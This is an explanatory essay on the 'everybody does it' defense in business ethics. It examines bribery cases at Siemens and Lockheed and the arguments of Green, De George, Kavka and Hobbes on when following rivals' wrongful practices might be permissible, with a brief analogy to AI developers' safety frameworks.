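# The "everybody does it" defense in business ethics and its limits

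## What does someone who says "everybody does it" claim?

Someone who answers an accusation of harmful or improper conduct with "everybody does it" claims that the conduct is permissible, or at least blameless, because others do the same. This defense comes up often in business because a firm that keeps a rule its rivals break may lose sales to them. Philosophers of business have argued for decades about when, if ever, this makes it permissible for the firm to break the rule too.

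Reinhard Siekaczek, a midlevel executive at the German engineering company Siemens, gave a version of this answer when he explained why he had run a bribery fund. *At Siemens, Bribery Was Just a Line Item* (Schubert and Miller, 2009) reports that from 2002 to 2006 he oversaw $40 million to $50 million a year, which managers and sales staff used to bribe officials abroad. His telecommunications unit paid $5 million in bribes for a mobile phone contract in Bangladesh, and the prime minister's son was among the recipients. "We thought we had to do it," Siekaczek said. "Otherwise, we'd ruin the company." He believed that without the bribes Siemens would lose contracts and its employees might lose their jobs. He knew the payments were illegal. After his conviction he still held that bribery was widespread, and he expected people to say only that Siemens had been unlucky.

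His reasoning rests on a factual claim about what other people do. Siemens loses a contract by staying honest only if a rival pays or the official refuses to deal with anyone who doesn't. The evidence for either in this case is thin. Losing bidders seldom file formal protests, as Schubert and Miller note, so it is hard to find out who lost to Siemens, let alone what they had offered. Prosecutors spoke of angry competitors shut out of contracts, but some of those competitors may not have paid anyone.

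### Four claims in one sentence

Even if the rivals did pay, it is unclear what Siekaczek would be entitled to conclude, because people use "everybody does it" to make quite different claims. Ronald Green (1991) separates these claims in *When is “Everyone's Doing It” A Moral Justification?*, using a list he credits to his colleague Walter Sinnott-Armstrong.

Sometimes the speaker means that the practice is harmless. If nearly everyone in an office occasionally takes a pen home and nobody minds, the number of people who do it is some evidence, though weak, that it is harmless. Bribery was routine at Siemens for decades, yet prosecutors said the rigged deals made people in poor countries overpay for roads, power plants and hospitals.

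Or the speaker may mean that, under a local convention, the act isn't the offense an outsider takes it for. A seller who opens with a price he doesn't expect to get isn't deceiving a buyer who knows how haggling works. Holley (1997), in *Breaking the Rules When Others Do*, takes seriously the possibility that what others do sometimes helps determine which rule is in force in a given setting. Someone who can show that this rule allows the act needs no further defense.

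Managers have made this claim about bribery. After Lockheed, the American aircraft maker, admitted to large payoffs abroad, *Time* reported that some managers called bribery an "ancient and accepted practice" in many countries. The chairman of a Chicago multinational condemned Lockheed for going beyond what was accepted, but thought there was a "gray area" in which American companies had to adopt local standards. His own company was about to add 5% to an Arab contract for an agent's fee. He knew much of the fee would go to officials and did not intend to ask for their names.

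The law once gave this view some support. Bribing a foreign official was legal under American law until 1977, according to Slate's *The Lockheed Redemption* (1997). German companies could deduct such bribes from their taxes until 1999. But Germany joined the international convention against foreign bribery in February 1999, three years before Siekaczek took charge of the money. Siemens also paid bribes in Norway, which has a reputation for clean government, so it is hard to see how local custom could have excused them.

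A third use of the sentence is to complain about punishment. The speaker may grant that the act was wrong but ask why the authorities picked him out when many others did the same. Siekaczek came close to this when he said that Siemens had merely broken the "11th Commandment", which is not to get caught. Selective enforcement can be unfair, but it does not change how wrong the act was. The complaint bears on blame, which is discussed later.

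The most ambitious claim is that the speaker may engage in a harmful practice because his competitors do. He does not deny the harm or appeal to a convention. Green proposes five conditions for this claim, which is the main subject from here on.

People don't usually accept "everybody does it" as a moral justification for an act that is otherwise immoral, as Richard De George points out at the start of his reply to Green, *Green and Everybody's Doing It* (1991). Children try it on their parents without success. De George adds that when Abraham pleaded with God to spare Sodom and Gomorrah, he asked for mercy if ten just men could be found there, and never suggested that anyone was just for doing what all the rest were doing. These observations about how people usually receive the argument put the burden of proof on the person who uses it, which seems right, but they don't show that he can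 never meet it.

### Justification, excuse and mitigation

Much of the confusion about the defense comes from failing to distinguish three kinds of reason. A justification makes an act permissible in the circumstances, so no blame is due. An excuse is a reason not to blame someone whose act was still wrong. Mitigation is a reason to blame or punish someone less, though they are still to blame.

In *Justification, Excuse, and Mitigation in Criminal Law*, the legal philosopher John Gardner distinguishes justification from excuse using two answers to the question "Why did you hit him?" "He was trying to strangle me" is a justification, because it explains why hitting him was the right thing to do. "He had been winding me up all afternoon and I finally lost my temper" is an excuse, because it concedes that hitting him was not the right thing to do but presents it as an understandable human reaction.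 If the teasing was too mild to excuse the blow, the court convicts, but the defendant can raise the teasing again as mitigation, a reason for a lighter sentence.

On Gardner's account, an act is justified only if it is right, all things considered. A company that matches its rivals usually wants to show something weaker. Edwards (2025), in *Justification as Excuse Plus*, describes a broad sense of the word in which an act is justified if it is not impermissible, even if it goes against the balance of reasons. Someone with better reasons to go to bed early does nothing impermissible by going out for a late drink with a friend. The broad sense is the useful one for business cases, because the firm has to prove only that it had no duty to refrain from copying its competitors, not that copying them was the best thing it could have done.

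Edwards also gives an example that shows why the facts about competitors matter. A man rushes at a woman, shouting and waving a samurai sword, and she kills him because she reasonably believes she must. If he was in fact no threat to anyone, she has an excuse for killing him but no justification. Similarly, a sales manager might pay a minister because he has good grounds to believe that every other bidder has done so, when in fact none has. His reasonable mistake may excuse him, but it can't justify the payment, because the justification depended on bribes that his rivals never paid.

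A company that is justified in matching its rivals may carry on and budget for next year's payments, while one that only has an excuse has acted wrongly and should stop as soon as it can. *Justification versus Excuse*, a section of a criminal-law textbook, makes the corresponding point that individuals deciding what to do should take the justifiable path over the wrongful but excusable one. An excuse helps someone who has already acted, but it is a poor basis for a plan, and Siemens managers planned their bribes every year.

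The distinction between a justification and an excuse also affects people who help. The textbook explains that someone who supplies a gun for a justified killing in self-defense is guilty of nothing. But a sane person who arms a deluded killer may be guilty of murder even if the killer goes free, because the excuse is personal to the killer. Siemens had more than 2,700 agreements with outside consultants, and such consultants delivered much of the bribe money. If the bribes were justified, consultants who knowingly passed them on could share the justification. If a manager merely had an excuse, such as terrible pressure, the consultants would need excuses of their own.

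An excuse also doesn't remove the duty to make amends. In *The Power of Excuses*, Paulina Sliwa imagines a housemate who is carefully washing a mug when it slips from her soapy hands. She has an excuse, but she still owes the mug's owner an apology and perhaps a new mug. Sliwa thinks a justified act can call for an apology too, so owing one doesn't prove that the act was wrong. But a firm that pleads an excuse can't treat the matter as closed once people have stopped blaming it.

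Siekaczek's "We had to do it" could be any of these claims, which is part of its appeal. As a justification, it would mean that Siemens did nothing wrong and could have gone on paying. As an excuse, it is weaker than it sounds. Green connects excuses with conditions such as incapacity and ignorance, but Siekaczek said that "we all knew what we did was unlawful". Sliwa counts duress as an excuse, but only if the threat disrupts a person's reasoning or self-control. Someone who calmly weighs the threat and then gives in has to argue that giving in was permissible. Companies mostly make decisions calmly, in meetings, which is one reason the defense has to rely so heavily on the claim that the conduct was permissible.

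### Where other people's conduct matters and where it doesn't

Two cases show that the claim is neither always good nor always bad.

Hitting people is ordinarily wrong, but a man who is under attack and has no other way to protect himself may use the force he needs to stop the attacker. The same blow would be wrong against a bystander, so the attacker's wrongdoing has changed what the man is permitted to do. Anyone who thinks that other people's wrongdoing can never make a difference has to explain why this case is not a counterexample.

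If most managers in an industry sexually harass their subordinates, a new manager who joins in can truthfully say that everybody does it, but that does nothing to make his conduct permissible. The woman he harasses has threatened nobody. Leaving her alone would take away nothing he was entitled to, and it would spare her his part of the abuse whatever the other managers did.

A person may defend himself against a single attacker, but harassment is wrong even if everyone in an industry does it. So the number of people who break a rule can't determine whether someone else may break it. The victim of an attack may hit back because he is in danger and because he is hitting the person who endangered him.

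Bribery for contracts falls between these cases. Siemens resembled the man under attack in that it stood to lose business and, if Siekaczek was right, jobs. But its bribes harmed the public, which paid inflated prices, and any honest bidder, which lost the work, rather than whichever rival had bribed first. Holley rejects the appeal to self-defense in arguments for breaking rules that others break, because it works only if self-defense is stretched into a cumbersome weighing of harms. That is a good objection to the analogy, but it doesn't show that the weighing would always go against the firm.

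Companies that build artificial intelligence can face a similar situation. A frontier developer, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, trains AI models at or near the limit of current capability. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on testing its models for dangerous capabilities, such as skill at breaking into computer networks, and on the safeguards it will then apply. Tests can delay a release, and safeguards can cost money or make a product less useful, so a careful developer may fall behind a careless one. A model with weak safeguards could harm people who are neither customers nor competitors of its developer.

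A developer under this pressure may say that its rivals take the same risk, and that if it alone held back, it would lose its place in the field without making anyone safer. Because it has published a policy on dangerous capabilities, it can't plausibly argue that those capabilities are harmless, so it has to argue that doing what its rivals do is permissible despite the danger.

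## Which conditions would make it permissible to follow the others?

Ronald Green's answer in *When is “Everyone's Doing It” A Moral Justification?* is a set of five conditions for someone who is deciding whether to join in a widespread but harmful practice. In plain words, they are:

1. Refusing would unavoidably cause serious loss or harm to him, or to people he is responsible for.
2. The harm his own conduct directly does to others would not outweigh the harm he avoids.
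3. Joining in would not encourage others to do the same or worse, even if everyone knew about it.
4. Refusing would not lead others to stop.
5. Refusing would unavoidably leave other people worse off, for instance because someone else would step in and do more damage.

People who say "everybody does it" usually mean that refusing to follow the practice would unavoidably cause serious loss, that refusing would leave the practice and its harm unchanged, or both. These are two of Green's conditions, but a firm that meets both still hasn't shown that it may join in, because it hasn't yet addressed the people its conduct would hurt or the example it would set.

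Green explains that the word "unavoidably" in the ruin test requires a reasonable and impartial comparison of the alternatives. A hardship counts as unavoidable if every way of escaping it would put the firm out of business, which is worse. But a firm that could escape it by finding another supplier, or by paying a smaller dividend for a year, can't claim that it had no choice.

Worried managers often have more alternatives than they see. Hughes, in *Breaking the Law Under Competitive Pressure*, imagines several makers of a product that buyers choose on price alone. One of them starts breaking a law that is costly to follow and cuts its price so far that the others can't match it lawfully without losing money. Hughes points out that they may still be able to sue, lobby for stricter enforcement, shame the lawbreaker in public, cut other costs or produce on a smaller scale. Sometimes none of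 this works and the honest firm will fail. Hughes thinks businesspeople are sometimes right to judge that they are in this position, but that they may also be tempted to deceive themselves about it.

Green has separate conditions for encouraging others and for failing to stop them because a company whose refusal would persuade nobody to stop may still do damage by joining in. Suppose three firms in an industry of twenty keep to the rule while the others break it. If one of the three gives up, the other two may decide that holding out is pointless. For this reason, Green thinks an argument by the philosopher Kurt Baier is incomplete. Baier had argued that if others won't refrain from a practice, nobody has a reason to make a sacrifice, because the bad effects will happen anyway.

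### Permission, duty and weighing

Someone who meets the first four conditions may join in, but he would also do nothing wrong by refusing and bearing the loss.

Unlike the others, the last condition can sometimes make joining in a duty, because refusing may be wrong if it would leave innocent people worse off. Green calls this the "Judenrat condition", after the Jewish councils in German-occupied Europe during the Holocaust. Council members often argued that they had to cooperate because the Germans would otherwise take direct control and make the Jewish population suffer even more. Green accepts the moral logic of this argument but adds that its factual premise usually proved tragically mistaken. That history is a good reason to be suspicious when a company uses the same argument to defend its sales.

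Green also allows that a manager may have a duty to go along with a bad practice if refusing would harm people in his firm or community to whom he has responsibilities. Since nearly every manager has employees to think of, the conditions are more generous to business than they first appear.

Many cases meet some of the conditions and fail others. Green calls the conditions prima facie, meaning that each has some weight but can be outweighed. In mixed cases he wants an impartial weighing, so the firm can't count its losses for more than a stranger's just because they are its own.

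The person who does the weighing is usually the person who stands to gain. Griffiths and Crisp, in *Must bribery always be unethical?*, note that this worries even consequentialists, who hold that only an act's consequences make it right or wrong. According to the paper, nearly all consequentialists would advise a businessperson who faces a possible bribe not to decide by calculating consequences, because self-interest and self-deception would skew the result. They would prefer a business culture in which nobody considers bribery at all. Green's conditions help a little because they make the manager answer specific questions about his alternatives and the people he would harm, though he still answers them himself.

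### Judging the act as a rule for everyone

Green thinks the conditions follow from the public and rule-like character of moral reasoning. Someone who judges that he may pay a bribe is in effect proposing a rule that anyone in a relevantly similar position may follow, and that everyone may know about. He then has to ask whether he could accept the rule if he considered everyone's interests impartially, including those of people the bribes would hurt.

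This explains why Green's conditions describe a rule between two extremes. An impartial person would reject a rule that let people join in any common practice whenever it suited them, because it would do a lot of harm for little benefit. A rule that always demanded compliance, even from people whom it would ruin and whose sacrifice would help nobody, also looks hard to accept. Green compares this way of thinking with John Rawls's "original position", in which people choose principles of justice without knowing what place they will have in society. Rawls used this imagined choice to express more basic considerations in moral reasoning, and Green sees his own approach similarly.

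An example by the philosopher Bernard Williams shows what the idea of a public rule adds. A murderer is about to kill twenty people but offers to spare them if a visitor kills one person himself. If the visitor considers only who will be worse off, he seems to have a duty to kill, because the twenty will die if he refuses. Green replies that the visitor must also consider what he would encourage if his conduct were a public rule. A rule of giving in to such offers would encourage anyone who wants to use other people as agents of violence.

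This reply to Williams isn't fully convincing. If nobody else will ever hear of the visitor's decision, giving in won't encourage further demands, and it is unclear why the effects of an imaginary public rule should count for more than twenty actual lives. Green answers that in moral reasoning we evaluate conduct as if it were public, even when it isn't, and the case for this view needs separate discussion. But the reply is much stronger for business, where demands recur and officials and competitors learn from what each firm does.

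### A payment at customs

Green's case about bribing customs officials shows how the conditions work together. A company wants to import goods into a country where the officials expect a payment before they release a shipment, and other importers pay. In Green's four versions of the case, refusing could lead to a short delay, a costly delay, the loss of the whole market or, for a small firm, collapse. His conditions give roughly the following answers.

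| If the company refuses | Serious and unavoidable loss? | Does harm to others outweigh the loss? | Would paying encourage more bribery? | Would refusing change the practice? | May it pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short delay | No | Yes | Somewhat | Perhaps | No |
| Costly delay | Perhaps | Probably | Somewhat | Perhaps | Probably not |
| Loss of the market | Yes | Uncertain | Yes, if the company is prominent | Perhaps, if it has influence | Depends on the weighing |
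| Small firm collapses | Yes | Probably not | Very little | No | Yes, but it need not |

If the delay is short, the company can wait, so it fails the ruin test. No other argument can make up for that, even if every other importer is paying.

A costly delay is a harder case. If the goods are fresh fruit, a week at the port may destroy them. But the company may be able to use another port, insure the cargo or send its next shipment earlier, and it has to try these options before it can call the loss unavoidable. It also has to consider the harm to other importers, because each payment gives the officials a reason to keep delaying those who don't pay, and some of them may be honest firms with less money.

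When the company stands to lose the whole market, the loss is clearly serious, so the remaining question is whether the company could change the practice. A company with a large market to lose often has some power to do so. It may be able to complain to a minister, ask its own government for help or organize a joint refusal with other importers. If so, it can't easily claim that refusing would change nothing. And if a prominent company pays, others are more likely to notice and to treat the payment as normal.

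The small firm has the strongest case for paying, and in this version the conditions permit it to. It faces collapse, nobody will follow its example whether it pays or refuses, and its one payment adds little to what the officials already collect.

Green also mentions prudential reasons for refusing to pay a bribe. Refusing may protect the firm from further extortion in the same country, while paying may damage its policies and its standing at home. The risk of further extortion also affects the ruin test, because a firm that compares one payment with the loss of its business leaves out the later payments that officials will probably demand once they know it pays.

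The permission for the small firm also fits awkwardly with Green's answer to Williams. If the public rule is that firms may pay when refusal would destroy them, a corrupt official has a reason to delay small firms long enough to threaten their survival, since a short delay will no longer get him his money. Green could reply that officials need no further encouragement in a port where everyone already pays. That seems right for such a port, but the permission then depends heavily on how common bribery already is, and it weakens as soon as a few importers begin to refuse.

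Threats of ruin may also be empty. Griffiths and Crisp describe a case from Griffiths's career as a management consultant in Latin America. A government minister told his firm that if it bid for a certain contract, it would get no more government work while that administration was in office. State-owned companies supplied over 95 percent of the firm's revenue in that market, so the threat looked ruinous. After much discussion, the firm decided that the minister was bluffing and didn't have the power to exclude it. It submitted a bid but didn't win. People have good reason to exaggerate their threats, but a manager who wants to give in has little reason to check whether they have done so.

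Griffiths and Crisp go further than Green in defending payment. In another case, Griffiths's firm had spent many unpaid hours helping a local government plan a recycling center. The day after officials opened the bids, people acting for the mayor and planning director asked the firm to contribute the same amount to each man's political party. Griffiths and Crisp argue that paying in such a case might be right. If the firm lost the contract, it would have to dismiss consultants with young families, and the community would lose a service it needed. Their argument depends on the good at stake, regardless of what other bidders do.

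Griffiths and Crisp also think that the community loses nothing by such a bribe, because the money comes entirely from the supplier. This is doubtful. In a third case, a partner in a joint bid to a state-owned bank reported a demand for three percent of the fee, which the bidders could absorb because they had built slack into their price. That price was higher than it had to be, so the bank may well have been paying for the bribe. Griffiths and Crisp do list some harms, including harm to the officials' election opponents and the chance that the payment will set a precedent. They leave open whether it would, although for Green this is one of the main things to settle.

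Hughes is stricter than Green about at least some small firms. He argues that businesspeople must obey laws that directly define who has the right to use which money and physical resources, even if their business fails as a result. His starting example is a small business that takes much of its income in cash while its competitors hide part of theirs from the tax authorities. If the owner pays his taxes in full, he may have to operate at a loss. Green's conditions might permit him to cheat if his share of the missing tax is small and nobody would copy him, but Hughes says he must pay in full.

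Hughes's reason is broadly Kantian. People shouldn't act on reasoning that would defeat their own purposes if they endorsed it in others. A business depends on other people to respect the laws that make its money and premises its own. Hughes thinks there are few or no natural rights to particular things, so the owner's claim to his cash rests only on these laws. The owner can't consistently break such laws when they are costly and expect others to keep them. Hughes doesn't extend the argument to every law, and he thinks fairness or self-preservation may justify breaking other types of law under competitive pressure.

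The customs payment could fall on either side of his line, depending on what it is for. If it buys the importer a lower duty, he is evading a tax, and Hughes's argument applies. If he has paid the full duty and the official demands something extra before releasing the goods, the importer isn't taking public money, and the official is the one interfering with his property. Green's permission for the small firm is much more plausible in this second case.

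Silver and Garofalo object in *Excusing Corporate Wrongdoing and The State of Nature* that Green's examples conflate working in a firm with acting on its behalf. The manager who pays is usually in no danger himself. In a country with unemployment benefits and job training, he and his employees can survive the end of the company with their most important interests intact. So they argue that only the firm could have a defense based on competition, and only if it is itself a moral agent whose survival matters morally. They also treat the defense as an excuse, whereas Green treats it as a justification.

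Silver and Garofalo conclude that small firms can't use the defense at all, because most philosophers who believe that companies can be moral agents think this is true only of large or complex organizations. This nearly reverses the result of Green's customs case, since the firm with the strongest claim to the defense in that example couldn't use it.

This objection seems hasty. Green's ruin test covers harm to people as well as to companies, and the owner of a small importing business may lose his savings and livelihood if it fails. Silver and Garofalo accept that state support isn't universal, and that people's vital interests may be insecure in very poor communities. A country where officials openly sell the release of goods may offer little help to the unemployed. Given Silver and Garofalo's objection, though, a manager who says that the company will be ruined should be able to say which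 people will suffer, and how badly.

### Infant formula and harm to outsiders

The harm from joining in was fairly modest in the earlier cases, but it is more serious in Green's case about infant formula. In the 1970s, companies promoted powdered formula to mothers in poor countries, where many families had no clean water to mix it with or diluted it too much to make it last. Babies who would have been safer on breast milk fell ill, and some died.

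Suppose a company expects that giving up this kind of promotion would lose it a great deal of money, and that its rivals would take over the customers it gave up. It may well pass both the ruin test and the futility test. Green still holds that the company may not continue the promotion, because even a heavy financial loss doesn't outweigh the deaths of children.

The main limit on the defense comes from comparing the harm a company would suffer by refusing to follow the others with the harm it would do by joining them. The customs payment might be permissible because the small firm's collapse is serious and one more payment does little harm. With infant formula, the company's loss could be many times larger and the harm to others would still outweigh it. Green notes that Marcus Singer, who wrote about the question "What if everyone did that?", had already recognized a similar limit on physical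 violence, which is that a man living among violent people may not use violence when his life isn't in danger.

Green's condition concerns the harm that a company's own conduct directly does. If a formula company's saleswoman persuades a mother to stop breastfeeding and the baby dies, the company has helped to cause that death, even though a rival's saleswoman might have called the next day. The company might object that it does no harm if its rivals would sell to the same mothers, because the same number of babies would die anyway. This objection relies on the replacement claim, which is that if one firm withdraws, others will do the same thing, perhaps in a worse way. It raises the questions of whether the rival's visit was certain and how much it should matter. Green examines the replacement claim in a case about marketing beer.

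The formula company's case on avoidability is also weaker than it may think. It could keep selling to mothers who can't breastfeed, but it has to stop promoting formula to women for whom the product is dangerous. Most business practices have a harmful part and a harmless part, and a firm that says it can't afford to stop should say which part it means.

Weighing money against children's deaths is easy, but Green's five conditions give much less help when the harm is less clear-cut. A factory that matches its competitors' emissions may slightly raise the risk of illness for a million people, none of whom will ever know whether the factory made them ill. Anyone weighing the harms impartially has to count this risk, because even a very small risk can mean several deaths among a million people. But managers will find it far easier to ignore than the death of a particular child, and the conditions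 set no threshold for how much evidence of such harm should stop them.

### The duty to work for common rules

Even when Green's conditions permit a firm to follow the others, the practice remains unacceptable. The firm still has a duty to speak against it and to work for rules that would bind everyone.

This duty follows from the permission itself. The small importer may pay because his refusal alone would ruin him and change nothing. Neither reason applies to a rule that binds all importers. If nobody pays, nobody loses business to a rival who does, and the officials lose their bribes. So a firm that pays only because it has no choice should want such a rule, and a firm that opposes the rule casts doubt on its own defense. Green cites Garrett Hardin's essay *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968), which describes the same structure. Each herder gains by adding another animal to a shared pasture,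 and together they destroy it. One herder cannot save the pasture by holding back, but all of them would gain from an enforced limit.

The philosopher Joseph Heath makes reform even more central. Silver and Garofalo report his example of the American pulp and paper industry, where around 2009 a regulatory loophole rewarded companies for burning more fossil fuel. Companies did so to avoid bankruptcy, although it clearly harmed the environment. A company that stopped alone risked failure, but closing the loophole would have removed the reward for every company. Heath holds that firms have an excuse for such conduct only if they have lobbied for a system that would have prevented it.

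The two views have different implications for a company that doesn't press for reform. If pressing for reform is a separate duty, the company wrongs people by its silence but may still have been permitted to do what its rivals did. If it is a condition of the defense, as Heath holds, the silent company loses the whole defense. Heath's version gives companies a stronger motive to seek reform. It also gives outsiders something they can check, since looking up a firm's lobbying record is far easier than estimating how much it would have lost by refusing to follow its rivals.

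Competition rarely justifies neglecting this duty. As Silver and Garofalo point out, lobbying for better rules is unlikely to cost a firm enough to put it at a disadvantage. In some countries a small importer who denounced the customs service by name would lose his business the next day, but he might still give evidence through a trade association. Silver and Garofalo also warn that companies sometimes capture their regulators and shape the rules in their own favor. A company that lobbies for a rule that will be expensive for its rivals but not for itself is pursuing an advantage and can't count this as working for reform.

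Industries do sometimes get common rules. In 1981 the World Health Assembly adopted an international code that restricts the promotion of breast-milk substitutes. After that, companies that had told themselves they couldn't stop alone had a shared standard to follow and much less reason to wait for their rivals.

Until there is a rule against the practice, a firm that is permitted to follow it may do so while campaigning for one. The firm can consistently favor a rule for everyone while refusing to be the only one who keeps it, though this may look hypocritical. Similarly, someone can argue for higher taxes without sending the government extra money.

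Continuing the practice becomes deceptive when the firm leads people to believe that it has already stopped. An importer can say "we have to pay these bribes, and we want the government to end them" without deceiving anyone, but he deceives people if he signs a public pledge against bribery and goes on paying. The deception is worse when others rely on it. Customers may choose him because they want an honest supplier, and a competitor may stop paying bribes because it trusts the pledge, and then lose business to him. He is then exploiting a competitor that complies, and can no longer say that he is only keeping up with everyone else.

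Published codes of ethics make this kind of deception easy. Griffiths and Crisp recall that the energy company Enron had a highly developed code, and that its chairman wrote in the foreword of a reputation for fairness and honesty. Enron was grossly misrepresenting its finances. A company that can't yet afford to keep a rule should leave the rule out of its code, or say plainly that it doesn't follow it.

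### De George's reply

De George's reply, *Green and Everybody's Doing It*, appeared in the same issue of *Business Ethics Quarterly* as Green's article. Besides the children and Abraham, its opening mentions businesspeople who claim that they may pay bribes in a given country because everyone else there does.

This argument also fails under Green's conditions. Every other importer pays in all four versions of the customs case, yet the company may not pay to avoid a short delay, while the small firm may pay to avoid collapse. De George's examples therefore count against "everybody does it" as a defense on its own, and Green can agree with all of them. They don't count against someone who shows that refusing would ruin him and help nobody, and that the harm he does is small by comparison.

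A more serious challenge for Green is whether his idea of a public rule adds anything to his argument. In *Everyone's Doing It*, his rejoinder in the next issue, Green (1991) refers to his own reading of Immanuel Kant's categorical imperative. Kant's first formula tells people to act only on principles they could will as universal law. Green reads it as a legislative metaphor in which each person is a lawmaker. He also cites *Forms and Limits of Utilitarianism* (1965), in which the philosopher David Lyons examined what happens when people ask "What if everyone did the same?"

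Lyons argued that asking what would happen if everyone did the same gives the same verdict as asking about the effects of the single act, if the description of the act includes everything relevant about how other people behave. This is a problem for any defense based on what others do. The importer's rule is "pay when everyone else already pays and refusing would ruin you". It applies only after the damage is done, so universalizing it may show only that one more payment makes little difference. Green's appeal to lawmaking would then be a roundabout way of weighing consequences.

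Green's best protection against this is the requirement that the rule be public. Lawmakers have to consider how people will respond once they know the rule, and officials who know that desperate firms are allowed to pay will make firms desperate. Counting the effects of one secret payment leaves this out, so Green's approach is stricter than simple consequence-counting. The requirement also makes it harder to justify the permission he gives most readily, the one for the small firm.

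Green has the stronger argument on the main question. What other people do can be part of a justification, because it affects what a manager would lose by refusing and what refusing would achieve. But a manager who proves that all his rivals pay has given only part of a justification. He must also show what he tried before he paid, and why other people should bear the harm for his sake.

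## Does the threat of ruin permit a firm to do as its rivals do?

The idea that nobody has to ruin himself by keeping rules that others break is much older than business ethics. Thomas Hobbes defended it in *Leviathan* (1651). His "laws of nature" are rules that people need to live in peace, such as keeping agreements and treating others as equals. In the chapter *Of Other Laws of Nature*, he argues that people must always want these laws to be followed, but don't always have to follow them. Someone who kept all his promises where nobody else did would "make himself a prey to others, and procure his own certain ruin". That would defeat the purpose of the laws, which is to keep people alive.

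Hobbes did not mean this as a general license. He held that someone who breaks the rules despite good assurance that others will keep them toward him is seeking war. He also answered an imagined "fool" who thinks it reasonable to break an agreement whenever doing so benefits him. Hobbes replied that once the other party has done his share, the reasonable course is to do one's own.

### Why restraint depends on others

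In *When Two 'Wrongs' Make a Right* (1983), Gregory Kavka applied Hobbes's idea to business. He starts from the view that much of morality is a system of mutual restraint for mutual benefit. A person who accepts the rule against theft gives up whatever he might have stolen, and in return other people leave his property alone, which for nearly everyone is worth more.

Each person could do even better, though, by breaking the rule while others keep it, which is called free-riding. Fear of punishment and a sense of fair play hold most people to the rule, but never everyone. Those who keep it then bear its full burden and get less in return. Suppose one of them breaks the same rule against the free-riders to recover what he lost. Kavka thinks this person does them no injustice, and they have no right to complain. If his vital interests are at stake, he can also plead self-defense in a broad sense,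 which makes his case much stronger.

Kavka illustrates this with two rivals stuck in an elevator, each pointing a gun at the other. Doing so would normally be wrong, but here it is a reasonable way for each man to defend himself against the other. Both may have been blameless beforehand, since each may have heard from a usually reliable source, mistaken this time, that the other was out to kill him.

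Following Hobbes, Kavka distinguishes offensive from defensive violations of moral rules. People commit offensive violations to gain an advantage over those who keep the rule, and defensive ones to avoid being disadvantaged by others who already break it. Kavka holds that offensive violations are unfair and wrong, while defensive ones are often permissible, especially when vital interests are at stake.

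Because the distinction depends on motive, it is hard to apply to a company. A bribe that keeps a firm from falling behind may also put it ahead, and its managers may want both. One test is whether the firm would stop paying bribes if it knew that its rivals had stopped; if it would continue, it was seeking an advantage.

The argument also has a gap, which Kavka himself later addresses. Bystanders and honest rivals can still complain, even if the free-riders can't object to being treated as they treat others.

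### The widget maker

In Kavka's main example, a manufacturer has agreed to sell a large number of widgets to an honest foreign government. His life's work, and that of many loyal subordinates, depends on the sale. Then a more corrupt group comes to power and demands bribes. Widget companies from other countries regularly pay such bribes and would gladly take over the deal. The manufacturer can't stop them, and he doesn't believe that pulling out would discourage corruption. Kavka concludes that the manufacturer may pay the bribes.

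Kavka reaches this verdict only because the case meets four restrictions, two of which he takes from Hobbes. The first is that no effective authority enforces the rule. Where the authorities punish free-riders, those who comply lose little and can take their competitors to court. The law must actually prevent misconduct to count as effective, since a firm can suffer badly from a rival's illegal acts if they go unpunished. Kavka's widget maker has no legal remedy, and by stipulation his own country doesn't prohibit bribery abroad.

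That stipulation would rarely hold today. Crippa, Malesky and Picci (2025) point out in *Making Bribery Profitable Again?* that every member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, has adopted a law against foreign bribery, as have eight other countries. Enforcement is much less uniform. American authorities brought 59 percent of the world's cases against companies between 2000 and 2018. A manufacturer in the widget maker's position would now probably be breaking his own country's law, while some of his rivals would face little risk of prosecution under theirs.

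The second restriction is that the firm must be vulnerable to its competitors. Hobbes assumed that people are equal enough that anyone could destroy anyone else, but companies differ enormously in strength. A very large company, or one dominant in its field, can't plausibly say that it must break the rules to survive because a smaller rival breaks them.

Kavka's third restriction is that the vital interests of the company's owners and employees must depend on it. He thinks a company has no significant right to survive for its own sake, and that any such right comes from these people. He presumes that, for most companies, collapse would seriously damage somebody's life prospects. Silver and Garofalo's point about unemployment benefits and job training suggests that he overestimates how often this is true, at least in rich countries.

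The fourth restriction, which Hobbes overlooked, is that what the violator has at stake must outweigh the harm to innocent bystanders and to competitors who keep the rule, together with the unfairness to those competitors. In the original widget case, the main losers are companies that offered bribes themselves. But if the manufacturer's refusal might lead to an investigation that removed the corrupt officials, Kavka thinks it becomes highly debatable whether paying the bribe is warranted. He says the same about the gunmen if the elevator is full of children.

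Kavka admits that he gives no weights for this comparison and leaves them to moral theory, but he does explain what to do when the answer is unclear. His Company X is considering deceptive advertising for a dangerous product because an unscrupulous competitor is hurting its business. The competitor probably won't put X out of business, though it might, and the owners and employees might recover if it did. A lawsuit might work. The advertising would harm consumers and an honest competitor, perhaps as much as the collapse of X would harm its own people. None of the restrictions clearly rules out the advertising, but Kavka concludes that together they make it wrong.

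Managers hardly ever know that refusing to do as their rivals do would ruin the company. They usually face a moderate chance of serious trouble and have a few remedies they haven't tried. Kavka treats those doubts as reasons against the violation, so a manager can't show that it is permissible by pointing out that nobody can prove the company would survive. This is probably the most useful part of his argument for managers.

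### Lockheed in Japan

Kavka compares the widget maker with Carl Kotchian, the president of Lockheed, who authorized bribes to sell the company's TriStar airliner in Japan. Lockheed was the largest American defense contractor, but in the late 1960s it decided to compete with Boeing and McDonnell Douglas in commercial airliners. According to The Harvard Crimson (1976), the TriStar program had taken $650 million in bank financing and threatened to bankrupt the company. Kotchian arrived in Japan in August 1972, about a year after a $250 million federal loan guarantee saved Lockheed.

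Within a day of his arrival, Kotchian had twice been asked for payoffs of 500 million yen, or about $1.7 million. The Bend Bulletin's *A. Carl Kotchian, Lockheed chief in aerospace bribery scandal, dies* (2008) reports that he paid Japanese politicians and businessmen a total of $12 million. He understood that some of the money would reach the office of the prime minister, Kakuei Tanaka. Lockheed sold 21 planes worth $430 million, so the bribes came to less than 3 percent of the price. Kotchian maintained that if Lockheed hadn't competed by "the rules of the games as then played", it would have lost the sale and the work it provided for tens of thousands of employees.

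It helps Kotchian's defense that American law didn't yet prohibit such payments and that, in Kavka's view, the government condoned or encouraged them. But after Kotchian testified to a Senate committee in 1976, Tanaka was convicted in Japan and received a four-year sentence. Japanese law could evidently punish a bribe once the facts came out, and Kotchian was one of the few people who knew them. A firm can't rely heavily on a lack of enforcement that its own silence helped cause.

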